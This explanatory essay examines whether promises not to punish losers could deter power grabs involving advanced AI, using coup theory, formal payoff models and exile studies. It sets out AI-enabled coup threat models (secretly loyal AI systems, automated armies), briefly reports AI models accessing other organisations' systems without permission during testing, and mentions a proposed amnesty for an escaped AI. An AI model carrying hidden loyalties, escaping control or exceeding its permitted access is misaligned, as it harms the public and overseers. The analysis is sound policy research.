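# Promises Not to Punish the Losers of a Struggle over Advanced AI

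## What the promise is and who could make it

A promise of non-retaliation commits whoever gains or keeps power not to punish specified people, firms or states for having opposed them, lost to them or held power before them. Governments, rebels and outgoing dictators have long bargained over such promises, usually to end a war or get a ruler to leave office. People who control very capable AI systems, or who fear a rival that does, might also be less inclined to seize power or cling to it if they expected not to be harmed after losing.

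Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, described one such case in April 2025. The group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a company that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and has kept it secret for months. Only a few dozen people are responsible for checking whether the systems are trustworthy, and the company's leaders and some executive branch officials make the big decisions. If the systems do obey these leaders and officials, Kokotajlo hopes they would hand power on democratically. But they may fear that doing so would lead to a backlash and a trial over reckless choices made early in the project, so they ask their AI systems how to escape this. Kokotajlo once thought the answer was for good people to get to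 AGI first, but he now expects that they too would feel the temptation.

A longer version appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same month. In one of its two endings, a committee of technology executives and government officials controls superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. The public eventually wants that power back, and the committee must either surrender it or use the AI to subvert democracy. The scenario gives several reasons why members might keep power. Some are ambitious and have no scruples. Some did illegal or unethical things on their way up and fear that "superintelligent sleuths" will find them out once power spreads. The AI might also show them a way to gain permanent control with very little risk of failure. A promise of non-retaliation could ease the fear of exposure, but it would not reduce the members' ambition or make permanent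 control harder to gain.

Investigators might ask about incidents like those AI developers have already disclosed. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Google has disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies, also during testing. Both developers came forward themselves, whereas Kokotajlo worries about decisions that a small group makes in secret, with more at stake.

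### How a few people could act on that fear

Fear of a trial endangers others only if the people who feel it can seize or keep power, which has always taken many accomplices. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains how coups work in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so in a crisis each tries to join the side that the others will back. Plotters therefore try to convince soldiers that the others will back the coup. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and rely on the lack of any reply to persuade everyone else. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest never find out that most of them disagree. But the plotters do need that tenth, and afterwards they need the country to function. Davidson recalls that discontent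 after a military coup in Ghana spread so widely that power went back to a more democratic government.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case that AI could remove both needs. An AI-enabled coup, in their sense, is a seizure of state power by a very small group, possibly one person, that relies on advanced AI where earlier plotters relied on human supporters. They name three risk factors:

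- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders could staff the army or the civil service with AI systems that obey them alone. In one of the report's illustrations, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone inside an AI company, most likely a chief executive, could build in a hidden allegiance. The systems would then pass it on to every later generation they help to design, including the ones that end up in weapons.
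- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have the use of AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design that is far ahead of anything available to those who might stop them.

Davidson told AXRP that secretly controlling 10% of the machines in a partly automated army would be enough for a coup, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their force, because the new rulers could replace the strikers, and later even their own loyalists, with AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar said that all of this would require much more capable AI than was available in April 2025, and that the routes that rely on loyal AI would also require armies and governments to deploy it.

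Replacing human accomplices with AI systems would also remove a legal deterrent. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law and lack many of a president's legal protections, which gives them strong reasons to resist abuses. AI systems would not fear criminal liability. This has an implication for promises that LawAI does not draw. A government facing an ordinary coup can weaken the plot by offering leniency to colonels who return to barracks. If machines do the colonels' work, the government can threaten or reassure only the few people at the top.

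### The four parts of a promise

For Kokotajlo's leaders, it is hard to settle who would make such a promise, whom it would protect, which acts it would cover and how long it would last. The sitting president may be willing to promise, but the trial could come under the next president, or be brought by a state prosecutor, whom no president controls. The promise might protect only the chief executive, or also the engineers who carried out orders and the officials who approved them. It might forgive concealing a test result but still allow prosecution for trying to rig an election. A promise that lapses at the next election is of little use to a 45-year-old who may live for decades after it. The underlying difficulty is that people who step down give up the power they could have used to enforce the bargain.

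The four parts come from how amnesties and exile deals work, so applying them to AI is an inference. But sources on AI do describe situations where such a promise could arise, and these involve three kinds of relationship.

| Relation | Who promises | To whom | For which acts | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to AI leaders | The sitting government and whoever may succeed it | Company leaders, and officials who worked with them | Risky or unlawful decisions from before they gave up control | Past several changes of government |
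| Government to companies | The government of the day | Firms that turn down a contract, an order or a takeover | The refusal itself | While the firm depends on the state for contracts and permits |
| Leading state to rivals | The state ahead in AI | Rival states and their rulers | Having competed, armed or declined to submit | As long as the lead lasts, perhaps for good |

In *AI 2027*, the President wants to concentrate computing power in OpenBrain, the leading AI firm, in November 2027. The heads of the other American AGI companies agree to support a soft nationalisation of their firms in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. The President then effectively shuts down the five largest trailing projects, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. These concessions reward chief executives for agreeing, whereas a promise of non-retaliation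 would protect one who refused. The question has since become less hypothetical. *Government control of AI has begun*, from the newsletter Transformer, described the US government in 2026 as finally regulating the deployment of AI models, "sort of", and the same issue reported that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that enraged some of its employees.

States fear being conquered or permanently subordinated by a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit to "avoid trampling adversaries" even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. The hope is that reassured rivals will not start a preventive war. The same fear can also make states careless as they race to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that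 officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an AI system strong enough to give a state the advantage over other states would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. If so, a government that has won the race could be promising restraint to foreigners just as its own courts and voters are losing the ability to constrain it.

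### Neighbouring ideas

Amnesties, pardons and immunities can all carry a promise of non-retaliation. An amnesty is a legal act that bars prosecution of a class of people for a class of past acts. A pardon usually forgives a named individual. Immunity blocks legal proceedings without making the conduct lawful. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but people can still intelligibly call his actions lawful or unlawful. The promise has to cover more than these legal devices do, because they only affect legal proceedings. A government can ruin a company without charging anyone, by cancelling its contracts and holding up its permits, and a pardon is no use to a country that expects an invasion. A legal device can also exist without the promise, as when an outgoing ruler writes himself an amnesty that his successors never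 accepted.

Deterrence discourages a power grab (an attempt to gain or keep control of a state, or of decisive AI capabilities, outside accepted rules) by threatening to punish it. A promise not to punish the losers makes it safer not to attempt one. The threat and the promise depend on each other, because a threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who expects to go to prison even if they step aside.

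Sharing the benefits of AI is different from promising not to punish the losers, though the two are easy to confuse because both narrow the gap between winning and losing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists commitments to share benefits among the possible ways for one country to make a race less dangerous. A share of the proceeds gives the loser something to gain but does not by itself protect them from the winner. For example, the winner could still jail a deposed official who receives large AI dividends.

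The phrase "protection from retaliation" also appears in whistleblower laws, and Forethought recommends such protection, along with secure channels for reporting. It usually shields a person who exposes the leaders from retaliation by an employer. For leaders with something to hide, strong whistleblower protection makes a trial more likely. Whistleblower protection and promises not to punish the losers overlap when the state does the punishing. Kokotajlo expects that a president whom the company has let in on the secret would react to a leak by thinking "Traitor!", and a government's promise not to prosecute the employee who leaked it would be a promise of non-retaliation in the full sense.

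*Model amnesty project*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word amnesty for an offer to an AI system rather than to a person, firm or state. It suggests that if an AI system escapes human control and has goals of its own, humans should offer to let it continue existing in exchange for obeying the law.

### Retaliation and accountability

Retaliation is harm that someone suffers because they were a rival or refused to cooperate. Accountability is liability under general rules that independent courts apply. The two are hard to tell apart when a winner prosecutes a defeated rival for a crime the rival did commit.

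Suppose a chief executive hid a dangerous test result from regulators and backed a president's failed attempt to stay in office illegally. The new administration charges him over the test result. The evidence is good, the act was already a crime when he did it, and the judge is independent. But the head of another company, who hid a similar result and backed the winners, is not charged. The trial holds the first man accountable for a real offence, and it is also retaliation because only he was charged. Arguments about "political prosecutions" so rarely end because both descriptions are true. Probably the best available test for retaliation is to ask what would have happened to an ally who did the same thing, although outsiders can seldom check the answer.

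AI could make this case much more common. Forethought's report notes that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders do so, including selectively against opponents. If AI investigators like the sleuths in *AI 2027* can find some offence in almost any executive's past, a new government can punish its opponents just by choosing whom to investigate, without fabricating anything.

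Davidson mentions on the AXRP podcast that opponents of a Venezuelan head of state jailed him for a while, and that he then got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. Hugo Chávez was in fact detained twice. In 1992 the state jailed him for leading a failed coup as an army officer, and in April 2002 officers who had just deposed him as elected president held him for about two days. A promise of non-retaliation is meant to rule out detentions like the second, but it would permit the first, as would the law of almost any country.

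Kokotajlo's leaders fear being tried for reckless decisions. If the decisions really were reckless and the court is fair, such a trial is accountability, not retaliation, so a promise that rules out only retaliation would still leave them facing it. Removing their fear would require forgiving real offences, which is much harder to ask of the public they put at risk.

### Where the evidence comes from

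Very little has been written directly about such promises. Kokotajlo spends a few sentences on the fear of trial in an essay about secrecy, where he proposes openness about what AI systems can do as the remedy. Forethought recommends rules for AI behaviour, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of capabilities, but does not propose leniency for anyone. It reasons that many leaders would consider a coup only if they were handed a clear opportunity, so it tries to remove the opportunity. The AI Futures Project's newer plan takes the same approach. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from the labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. A promise of non-retaliation would address motive, which these plans mostly do not.

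*Demonstrating Restraint* comes closest to a full treatment of these promises, but it deals only with states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions what an AI developer would give up by making "soft-commitments" and whether developers can build models in a way that signals non-aggression. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the wider problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that there are ways to reduce the risk but that very few people are working on them.

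Most of the evidence has to come from outside writing on AI. Political scientists have studied why rulers leave office or refuse to, and what happened to those who accepted amnesty or exile. Economists and theorists of war have worked out when one side can believe another's promise. AI writers have begun to borrow from this work. For example, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* reviews the causes of war with reference to the political scientist James Fearon. None of the studies they borrow from involved a loser who might have superintelligent advisers or a winner who could do without human supporters, so applying the results to AI always requires a further inference.

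## How the cost of losing affects the choice to seize power

Anyone who could seize power, or refuse to give it up, has to weigh the possible outcomes of trying against life after standing aside. A short formula helps show which parts of that choice a promise could change. The formula and its numbers are illustrative and not based on any study of real plotters.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. W is the value of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and L the value of standing aside and living under whoever governs instead. The attempt is worth making if

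pW + (1 − p)F > L

The left side is the average result of trying, with success and failure weighted by how likely they are.

Take the chief executive in Kokotajlo's scenario, who must decide whether to hand over control. He puts his chance of seizing power at 50%. Winning would be worth 100 to him and failing −100, since failed plotters can expect a life sentence or worse. If he hands over control, he expects a trial and a few years in prison, which he values at −20. Trying to seize power is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 on average, which is better than −20, so he makes the attempt.

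Now suppose the government promises not to punish him for anything he did before handing over, and he believes it. Retiring with his freedom and fortune is worth 20 to him. Trying to seize power is still worth 0, so he retires.

He may not fully trust the promise. If he thinks the government will keep its word with probability q, standing aside is worth 20q − 20(1 − q), or 40q − 20. This is 0 when q is 0.5, so he needs to think the promise is at least as likely to be kept as broken. He would need more confidence if handing over control exposed him to something worse than the trial he feared. For example, if a broken promise would be as bad for him as a failed coup, q would have to be about 0.83.

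Even if he trusts the promise completely, it won't deter him if his chances are good. At a 90% chance of success, trying to seize power is worth 80 to him, far more than the 20 he gets from a quiet retirement. The promise also fails if it spares plotters who try and lose. If that raises F, the value of a failed attempt, from −100 to −20, then trying at even odds is worth 40, which is also more than retirement.

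| Case (W = 100 throughout) | p | F | L | Value of trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.5 | −100 | −20 | 0 | Tries |
| Promise, fully believed | 0.5 | −100 | 20 | 0 | Stands aside |
| Same promise, better odds | 0.9 | −100 | 20 | 80 | Tries |
| Promise that also spares failed plotters | 0.5 | −20 | 20 | 40 | Tries |

### Whom the promise would stop

Rearranging the formula shows that he would try if his chance of success were above (L − F)/(W − F), which is 40% without a promise and 60% with one. The promise therefore deters only people whose chances are between 40% and 60%, since those with lower chances would not have tried anyway and those with higher chances will still try.

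If the promise also covers failed plotters, the threshold drops to 33%, which is lower than with no promise. A government that forgave every loser would therefore encourage more attempts to seize power than one that forgave nobody, which is the basic reason to exclude future plotters from any leniency.

The promise reduces the penalty for losing but doesn't change the prize for winning, which advanced AI may make much bigger. Someone who controlled superintelligent AI might rule everyone else permanently, while an ordinary coup leader gets a few insecure years in power. If the prize, W, is 1,000 instead of 100, our executive would try at odds above 7% without the promise and above 11% with it. Almost nobody's odds fall in such a narrow range. AI may also raise p, the chance of winning, by replacing human accomplices.

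But AI could also make a promise more useful, because AI investigators could make handing over power more frightening than it is today. If standing aside without a promise were worth −60, the executive would try to seize power at any chance of success above 20%, and the same promise would deter any executive whose chance was between 20% and 60%. Whether AI makes these promises more or less effective depends on which grows faster, the prize for seizing power or the fear of handing it over, and nobody has measured either.

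A promise not to punish the losers does not sway people driven by ambition or ideology the way it sways people driven by fear. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, lists "a sheer desire for power, ambition, or vanity" among the sources of conflict in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of his 2019 book *Crises of Democracy*. In the formula, an ambitious person has a higher W. If ruling is worth 200 to the executive, a gamble at even odds is worth 50, so he would turn down a safe retirement worth 20. An ideologue may have a low L that no personal guarantee can raise, because he dreads the other side governing. A company head who sincerely thinks that nobody else can be trusted with AGI is in this position, and an offer of immunity would not address his concern. Przeworski adds that every society has a fringe of fanatics who act without considering the consequences, and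 the formula does not describe them.

### Why defeated rulers accept defeat

Przeworski is better known for using a similar comparison in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which gave the standard account of why anyone leaves office after losing an election. According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, Przeworski dismissed the idea that politicians step down out of admiration for democracy. He argued that they step down if accepting the result is better for them than challenging it, which it often is because they might win the next election in a few years. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) states his condition more exactly: every relevant group must get more in total over time from complying than from subverting the system.

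Przeworski reduces the argument to a coin toss in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). In each round, the winner takes a share x of the pie, which is more than half, and the loser gets the rest. The incumbent wins the next toss with probability e. If the loser accepts defeat, they get 1 − x now plus the value of later rounds. They accept if that total is more than a rebellion would bring. The winner makes the same kind of comparison before agreeing to toss again.

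An invented example shows how much depends on the next toss. Suppose the coin is fair, the winner of each toss takes 0.8 of the pie and the loser gets the rest, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Losing today is then worth 4.7 in total, and winning is worth 5.3. If the winner can cancel all future tosses, the loser gets 0.2 a round forever, worth 2 in total, while the winner gets 8. The gap between winning and losing grows from 0.6 to 6. Now suppose the loser can rebel, with an even chance of capturing the whole pie for good, which would be worth 10, and that fighting reduces the loser's payoff by 1. Rebelling is then worth 4, so the loser accepts defeat if the tosses will continue, which is worth 4.7, but rebels if they are cancelled, since accepting that is worth only 2.

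Przeworski wrote in a 1991 book that unless institutions keep winners from entrenching an early advantage, "losers must fight the first time they lose", because waiting only worsens their chances (quoted in Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer, 2018, *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*).

None of this work is about AI, but it implies that a promise not to punish the losers would have to be unusually generous in a race to superintelligence. A decisive strategic advantage would leave the loser no later chance to win power. The promise cannot restore that chance; it can only raise what the loser gets in each round. In the example, the winner would have to double the loser's share from 0.2 to 0.4 permanently just to make rebellion no better than submission. Losers in an ordinary democracy need much less generosity because they can expect to return to power.

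Przeworski's theory also depends on vote counts roughly predicting who would win a fight. He argues that they do when most men are about equally strong or equally armed, so the minority has good reason to give in and the majority has some idea of how far it can push the minority. Vote counts stop predicting this once war becomes professional and technical, and an army of AI systems would be an extreme case. A president who lost by ten million votes but whose machines obeyed him might still put his chance of keeping power at 90%. At those odds, the executive in the example ignored a promise he fully believed.

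Some historical evidence suggests that rulers leave more readily once they have seen others leave safely. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose". Looking at about 3,000 elections since 1788, Przeworski finds that countries took an average of nine elections to change governing party for the first time, 3.4 more for the second change and 2.3 more for the third. He infers that the first handover is the hardest because nobody knows what the winners will do to the people they replace.

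Fear may not be the only explanation. Some countries may have had many peaceful handovers because they were rich, since Przeworski's 1999 paper reports that no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher per capita income than Argentina had in 1976. But if he is right about first handovers, the first people asked to give up control of superintelligent AI would be in the worst position, because nobody would have done it before them.

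### Limiting what winners can do

Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, approached the problem from the winner's side. A constitution can forbid a government to seize its opponents' property, but someone has to enforce the ban. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that limits last only if respecting them is in officials' own interest, which it is when they expect citizens to act together against any official who oversteps. This is hard to arrange because citizens disagree about what their rights are. A clear written rule or a pact among rival elites can help by settling in advance what counts as a violation.

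What Weingast calls the limit condition is the part of the theory closest to a promise of non-retaliation. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* (2010) that people who feel threatened by the government may support a coup to protect themselves, and that they are less likely to do so when they have less to lose. A lasting constitution must therefore protect "what those with the power to disrupt democracy hold most dear". They cite Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as places where high stakes led to coups. In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025), Rodriguez and Weingast go further and say that every successful constitution meets the condition. They acknowledge the drawback that a government that cannot threaten powerful groups also cannot do everything its voters want.

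Chicago Policy Review's *The Institutional Design of Sustainable Democracy* (2015) reports Weingast's view that Salvador Allende's elected government in Chile broke the limit condition because nothing restrained it from sweeping land reform. Przeworski's 2019 chapter describes a conflict with no peaceful solution. The governing coalition insisted on nationalising some large firms all at once, and the opposition would accept only one firm at a time. A guarantee strong enough to reassure the owners would have stopped the government from doing what it most wanted to do. Przeworski also thinks it impossible to tell whether different institutions would have saved Chilean democracy, which is a reason not to treat 1973 as proof of the theory.

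Helmke and Paine object in particular to one-sided protections. They argue that these stabilise a democracy only where the protected side could otherwise overthrow it by force. Once that danger has passed, the protections tend to become a partisan advantage, which the protected side has a reason to extend. Their main example is the modern United States, where they think the Senate and the Electoral College increasingly favour one party, though it could not realistically take power by rebellion.

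Their objection agrees with the formula's result for people with poor odds. An executive with a 10% chance of seizing power would not try anyway, so giving him immunity would prevent nothing and would deny the public a trial it may be entitled to. A government making such promises would have to judge which AI leaders are dangerous enough to need them. That could give the others a reason to look more dangerous than they are.

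### Two rivals who each fear the other

The analysis so far has considered only one side's decision. In a race between companies or states, standing aside is also risky because the rival may then take everything. Good Authority describes how this kind of fear can cause a democracy to break down. If one party tries to overturn an election, the other concludes that it will never win again if that party regains power, and becomes less willing to follow the rules itself. The first party notices this, and its confidence falls too.

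Suppose each side's position is worth 20 if neither tries to seize power and −100 if the other side takes control. Let r be the chance that the rival takes control if this side holds back. Holding back is now worth 20(1 − r) − 100r, or 20 − 120r, while trying to seize power at even odds is still worth 0. A side will therefore hold back only if it thinks r is below one in six. When either side prepares for the worst, it raises the other's estimate of r.

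The worse defeat would be, the less suspicion it takes to justify seizing power. If being dominated is worth −1,000, a suspicion of about 2% is enough. Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast reached a similar result in a 1999 model of ethnic war in Yugoslavia. According to *De Figueiredo and Weingast*, a set of unsigned study notes on Wikisum, people who expect to suffer badly enough as victims will back a nationalist leader even if they think an attack unlikely. Ordinary Serbs could not tell whether Slobodan Milošević or the Croats had caused the rising tension, and Croatian reactions seemed to confirm his warnings. Milošević was unsure of his political future and gained from the fear. Officials whose budgets or careers depend on an AI race might have a similar motive to cast doubt on a rival's promise, although this is a guess by analogy.

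Davidson applies this two-sided logic to AI. He argues that the incentive to race is much stronger if a human takeover is possible, because the winner could get a decisive strategic advantage and the loser would be completely dominated. In the formula, W goes up and the value of holding back goes down. Davidson gives this as one reason why measures against human takeovers need not make a takeover by AI systems more likely. Such measures would reduce both the prize for winning and the penalty for losing, whereas a promise not to punish the losers would reduce only the penalty.

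It would still help if each side fully believed that the other would treat it decently after winning. Living under the rival would then be worth −20 instead of −100, and each side could tolerate a suspicion of up to one in two. But this works only if the winner spares a rival who held back and not one who raced and lost. Sparing both also raises F to −20, which makes trying worth 40 again. This is a problem for states, because the promise they would most like from a leader in AI is that it will not punish them for having competed. Such a promise might make a preventive attack less tempting if it excluded attackers, but it would also make racing less risky.

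Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology, gives a different set of payoffs for two great powers in *Coercive Cooperation*:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A +95, B +95 | A −100, B +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A +100, B −100 | ±100? for both |

The question mark stands for an arms race whose outcome neither side can predict. The 95 is so high because Drexler expects advanced AI to produce such abundance that sharing it peacefully would be worth almost as much as owning everything. He thinks informed states that trusted each other would choose to cooperate. In his account, states do not cooperate because they assume that AI cannot give both sides a secure defence. No state will accept subordination, so an arms race looks like the only realistic option.

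Taken literally, the table does not quite support him, since a state that is certain of its rival's cooperation still gains 5 points by betraying it. But if a bid for domination had more than a 2.5% chance of ending in defeat, which is worth −100, it would be worth less than the 95 points from cooperating. Even the executive with a 90% chance of success, whom no promise could stop, would stand aside if doing so were worth 95 to him.

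A share of the gains would stop a ruler from seizing power, but forgiveness alone could not provide one. A promise not to retaliate would change the −100 in Drexler's table, which is the payoff for a state that cooperates and is betrayed. Drexler admits in a footnote that his figures rest on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". A ruler who valued those joys at another 50 points would try to seize power even if the chance of failure were as high as 22%.

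## Evidence that fear of punishment keeps rulers in office

If the formula is right, a ruler who expects worse treatment after leaving office will try harder to stay. Political scientists disagree about whether real rulers behave this way. In September 2011 Kathryn Sikkink argued in the *New York Times* that countries that prosecuted former officials for human rights abuses later suffered fewer abuses. James Hollyer (2011) replied on the blog The Monkey Cage that the threat of a trial gives autocrats a reason to stay in office, because they are unlikely to be prosecuted while they hold it.

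Both could be right, because they were describing different countries. In the conference draft *The Price of Justice*, Krcmaric (2014) points out that Sikkink's statistical work with Hunjoon Kim covered only countries already moving towards democracy or peace. A dictator who watched trials in a neighbouring country and decided never to leave office would not appear in their data. Testing Hollyer's claim requires data on rulers who could still choose whether to leave.

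### Who stopped going into exile after 1998

Daniel Krcmaric, a political scientist at Northwestern University, studied exile. A ruler who flees abroad gives up power, but he escapes the domestic enemies who could break any promise to him once he had no army. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until he died. In 2011 several states offered Muammar Gaddafi sanctuary, but he stayed in Libya and fought to the death.

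Krcmaric's explanation is that Gaddafi could no longer count on another country to shelter him. Foreign governments can do little to a sitting ruler because he commands an army. But they can put pressure on a country that shelters a former ruler, and that country gains almost nothing by protecting him. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Krcmaric reports that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to do so.

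The dividing line is 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. No foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international crimes. The arrest is useful to researchers because other dictators, such as Gaddafi, did not cause it, yet it gave them information about how safe they would be in retirement. It should have worried only rulers responsible for atrocities, so other rulers serve as a comparison group. If exile had become harder for all rulers after the Cold War, both groups should have stopped fleeing abroad.

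Krcmaric's 2014 draft uses one observation for each leader in each year, with 5,257 for 1960–1997 and 2,224 for 1998–2010. He counts a leader as culpable from the year in which state agents begin a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants from one group. He controls for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the government, how closely the country votes with the West at the United Nations, and whether it is a democracy. The yearly rate of exile for culpable leaders fell almost eightfold from the first period to the second, while the rate for other leaders stayed nearly the same.

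Krcmaric also tried to rule out other explanations. He looked only at 1989–1997, after the Cold War but before Pinochet's arrest, and found no difference between the two groups. He tested for the sharpest break in the whole series, without specifying a date in advance, and found it at 1997, the last year before the arrest. Leaders who commit atrocities despite the new threat of punishment might also be unusually willing to take risks, and so would never have left anyway. To account for this, he modeled the decisions to commit atrocities and to leave office together, and got the same result.

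The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The draft put the ratio at about seven and the published article put it at six, both with a wide margin of error. Exile is rare, so the estimate for the later period depends on few cases. The draft's coefficient of −2.10, with a standard error of 0.85, implies that a culpable leader's odds of going into exile are about eight times lower than another leader's, with a 95% range from 1.5 times to more than 40 times.

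It is also unclear how much of the change is due to Pinochet's arrest, because governments signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the same year. Krcmaric's draft dismisses the treaty as an explanation because the court could not try crimes committed before 2002 and has no police. His later summary for general readers, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, cites both events as reasons 1998 was a watershed. The uncertainty hardly matters for the premise, since both events would have made leaving office more frightening.

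A more serious problem is that the data record only who went into exile, not who refused an offer of it. Some culpable leaders may have wanted to leave but found no country willing to take them. Others may have stepped down and stayed at home under a local guarantee, and the data would also count them as not exiled. Some evidence suggests that rulers think about courts when they choose where to go. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2017), in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, tracked every dictator who had gone into exile since 1946 and found that they tend to avoid democracies, except major powers allied with them.

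### Longer wars and fewer atrocities

A ruler who cannot leave office safely should also fight longer. Krcmaric's draft tests this on civil wars, counting each pairing of a government and a rebel group as a separate conflict. Across 94 such conflicts from 1998 to 2010, a war under a culpable leader was about half as likely to end on any given day as a war under a leader who was not culpable. Krcmaric found no statistically significant difference for 1960–1997.

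But even before 1998, wars under culpable leaders seem to have lasted longer than wars under other leaders. They were about a fifth less likely to end on a given day, though this difference could be due to chance. The theory depends on whether the gap widened after 1998, which is hard to tell from the draft's figures. A rough comparison of the two coefficients, treating the periods as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.18, so a widening this large could easily be due to chance. The same comparison for exile gives about 0.02. The longer wars may also have nothing to do with courts, since governments may be more likely to massacre civilians in wars they are struggling to win, and those wars would last longer anyway. The exile result is therefore better evidence for the premise than the war result.

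Fear of punishment can also deter atrocities, since a ruler who wants to keep exile available has a reason not to order massacres. Krcmaric's doctoral dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He calls this a justice dilemma because the same threat that deters a ruler from killing civilians gives one who has already done so a reason to fight on. The atrocity figure compares two periods, so the effect of the threat is harder to separate from other changes in the 1990s. If the threat explains even part of the drop, a promise that restored a safe exit for everyone would give up some of that deterrence.

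The threat of a trial can still deter someone who is deciding whether to conceal a dangerous test result, but it can only frighten someone who has already concealed one.

### Rulers with a party or an army behind them

How a former ruler lives depends only partly on the courts. *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright 2015) examines whether prosecutions in neighbouring countries discourage dictatorships from democratising. Studying neighbours avoids the problem that a dictator usually controls his own courts and can prevent them from trying him. A trial across the border may still suggest what would happen to him if he lost that control.

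"Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival" found that personalist dictatorships, where one individual holds power rather than a party or an officer corps, were less likely to democratise when their neighbours prosecuted human rights abusers. It found no such effect in other dictatorships.

Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that some dictators and their supporters can protect their interests after a transition. A well-organised ruling party can contest the new elections and perhaps win them. Taiwan's Kuomintang, for example, won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996, after decades of authoritarian rule. Even in opposition, a party with enough seats can block laws that would expose its former leaders to prosecution. An army can threaten a coup if prosecutors pursue its generals. *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (2011), an early account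 of their work, notes that personalist rulers typically have neither a strong party nor a threatening military, so once out of office they depend on the goodwill of people they persecuted.

The early analysis found no relationship between prosecutions in neighbouring countries and the chance that one dictatorship would give way to another. This fits the theory, since courts typically punish dictators after a country becomes a democracy. It also makes it less likely that prosecutions merely happened to be common in regions where dictators were secure. In that case, prosecutions should have been associated with fewer exits of every kind, including this one.

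The finding is a correlation, and it uses personalism as a proxy for a lack of guarantees, which Escribà-Folch and Wright did not observe directly. Personalist regimes differ from others in many ways, and a ruler who has spent years destroying independent institutions may cling to power for reasons unrelated to trials. But the difference between regime types is hard to explain if fear of punishment plays no part, and it suggests that the same threat matters most to people with nobody to protect them.

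### What happens to rulers who leave

The fates of former rulers help show whether a ruler's fear of punishment is exaggerated. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) compiles data on how leaders lost office and what happened to them afterwards. About 8% of those who left in a regular manner, under their country's rules and norms, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those removed by irregular means such as a coup. H. E. Goemans, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, argues that coup leaders have a reason to prevent the person they overthrew from organising a comeback.

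Leaders who leave office by the rules mostly live in places where the rules already protect them, so the gap does not mean that an embattled dictator could cut his risk from 80% to 8% by resigning. Exile is also not always much of a punishment. In *Life after exile*, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) tracked exiled leaders and found that the majority eventually returned home and resumed power. They conclude that researchers should reconsider grouping exile with prison and execution. Excluding exile from the count would lower Goemans's 80%, and the finding also gives new rulers a practical reason to worry about predecessors who are still free.

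Goemans thinks that fear of punishment affects a leader's policies as well as when he leaves office. His earlier work on the First World War found that this fear explained why German and Russian leaders kept fighting after they realised they were losing. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) models the idea formally. In the model, a leader is more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on his hold on office and when losing office would bring milder punishment. Debs and Goemans report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. This result supports the model as a whole, but it is less direct evidence about fear than a study of which leaders leave office and which stay.

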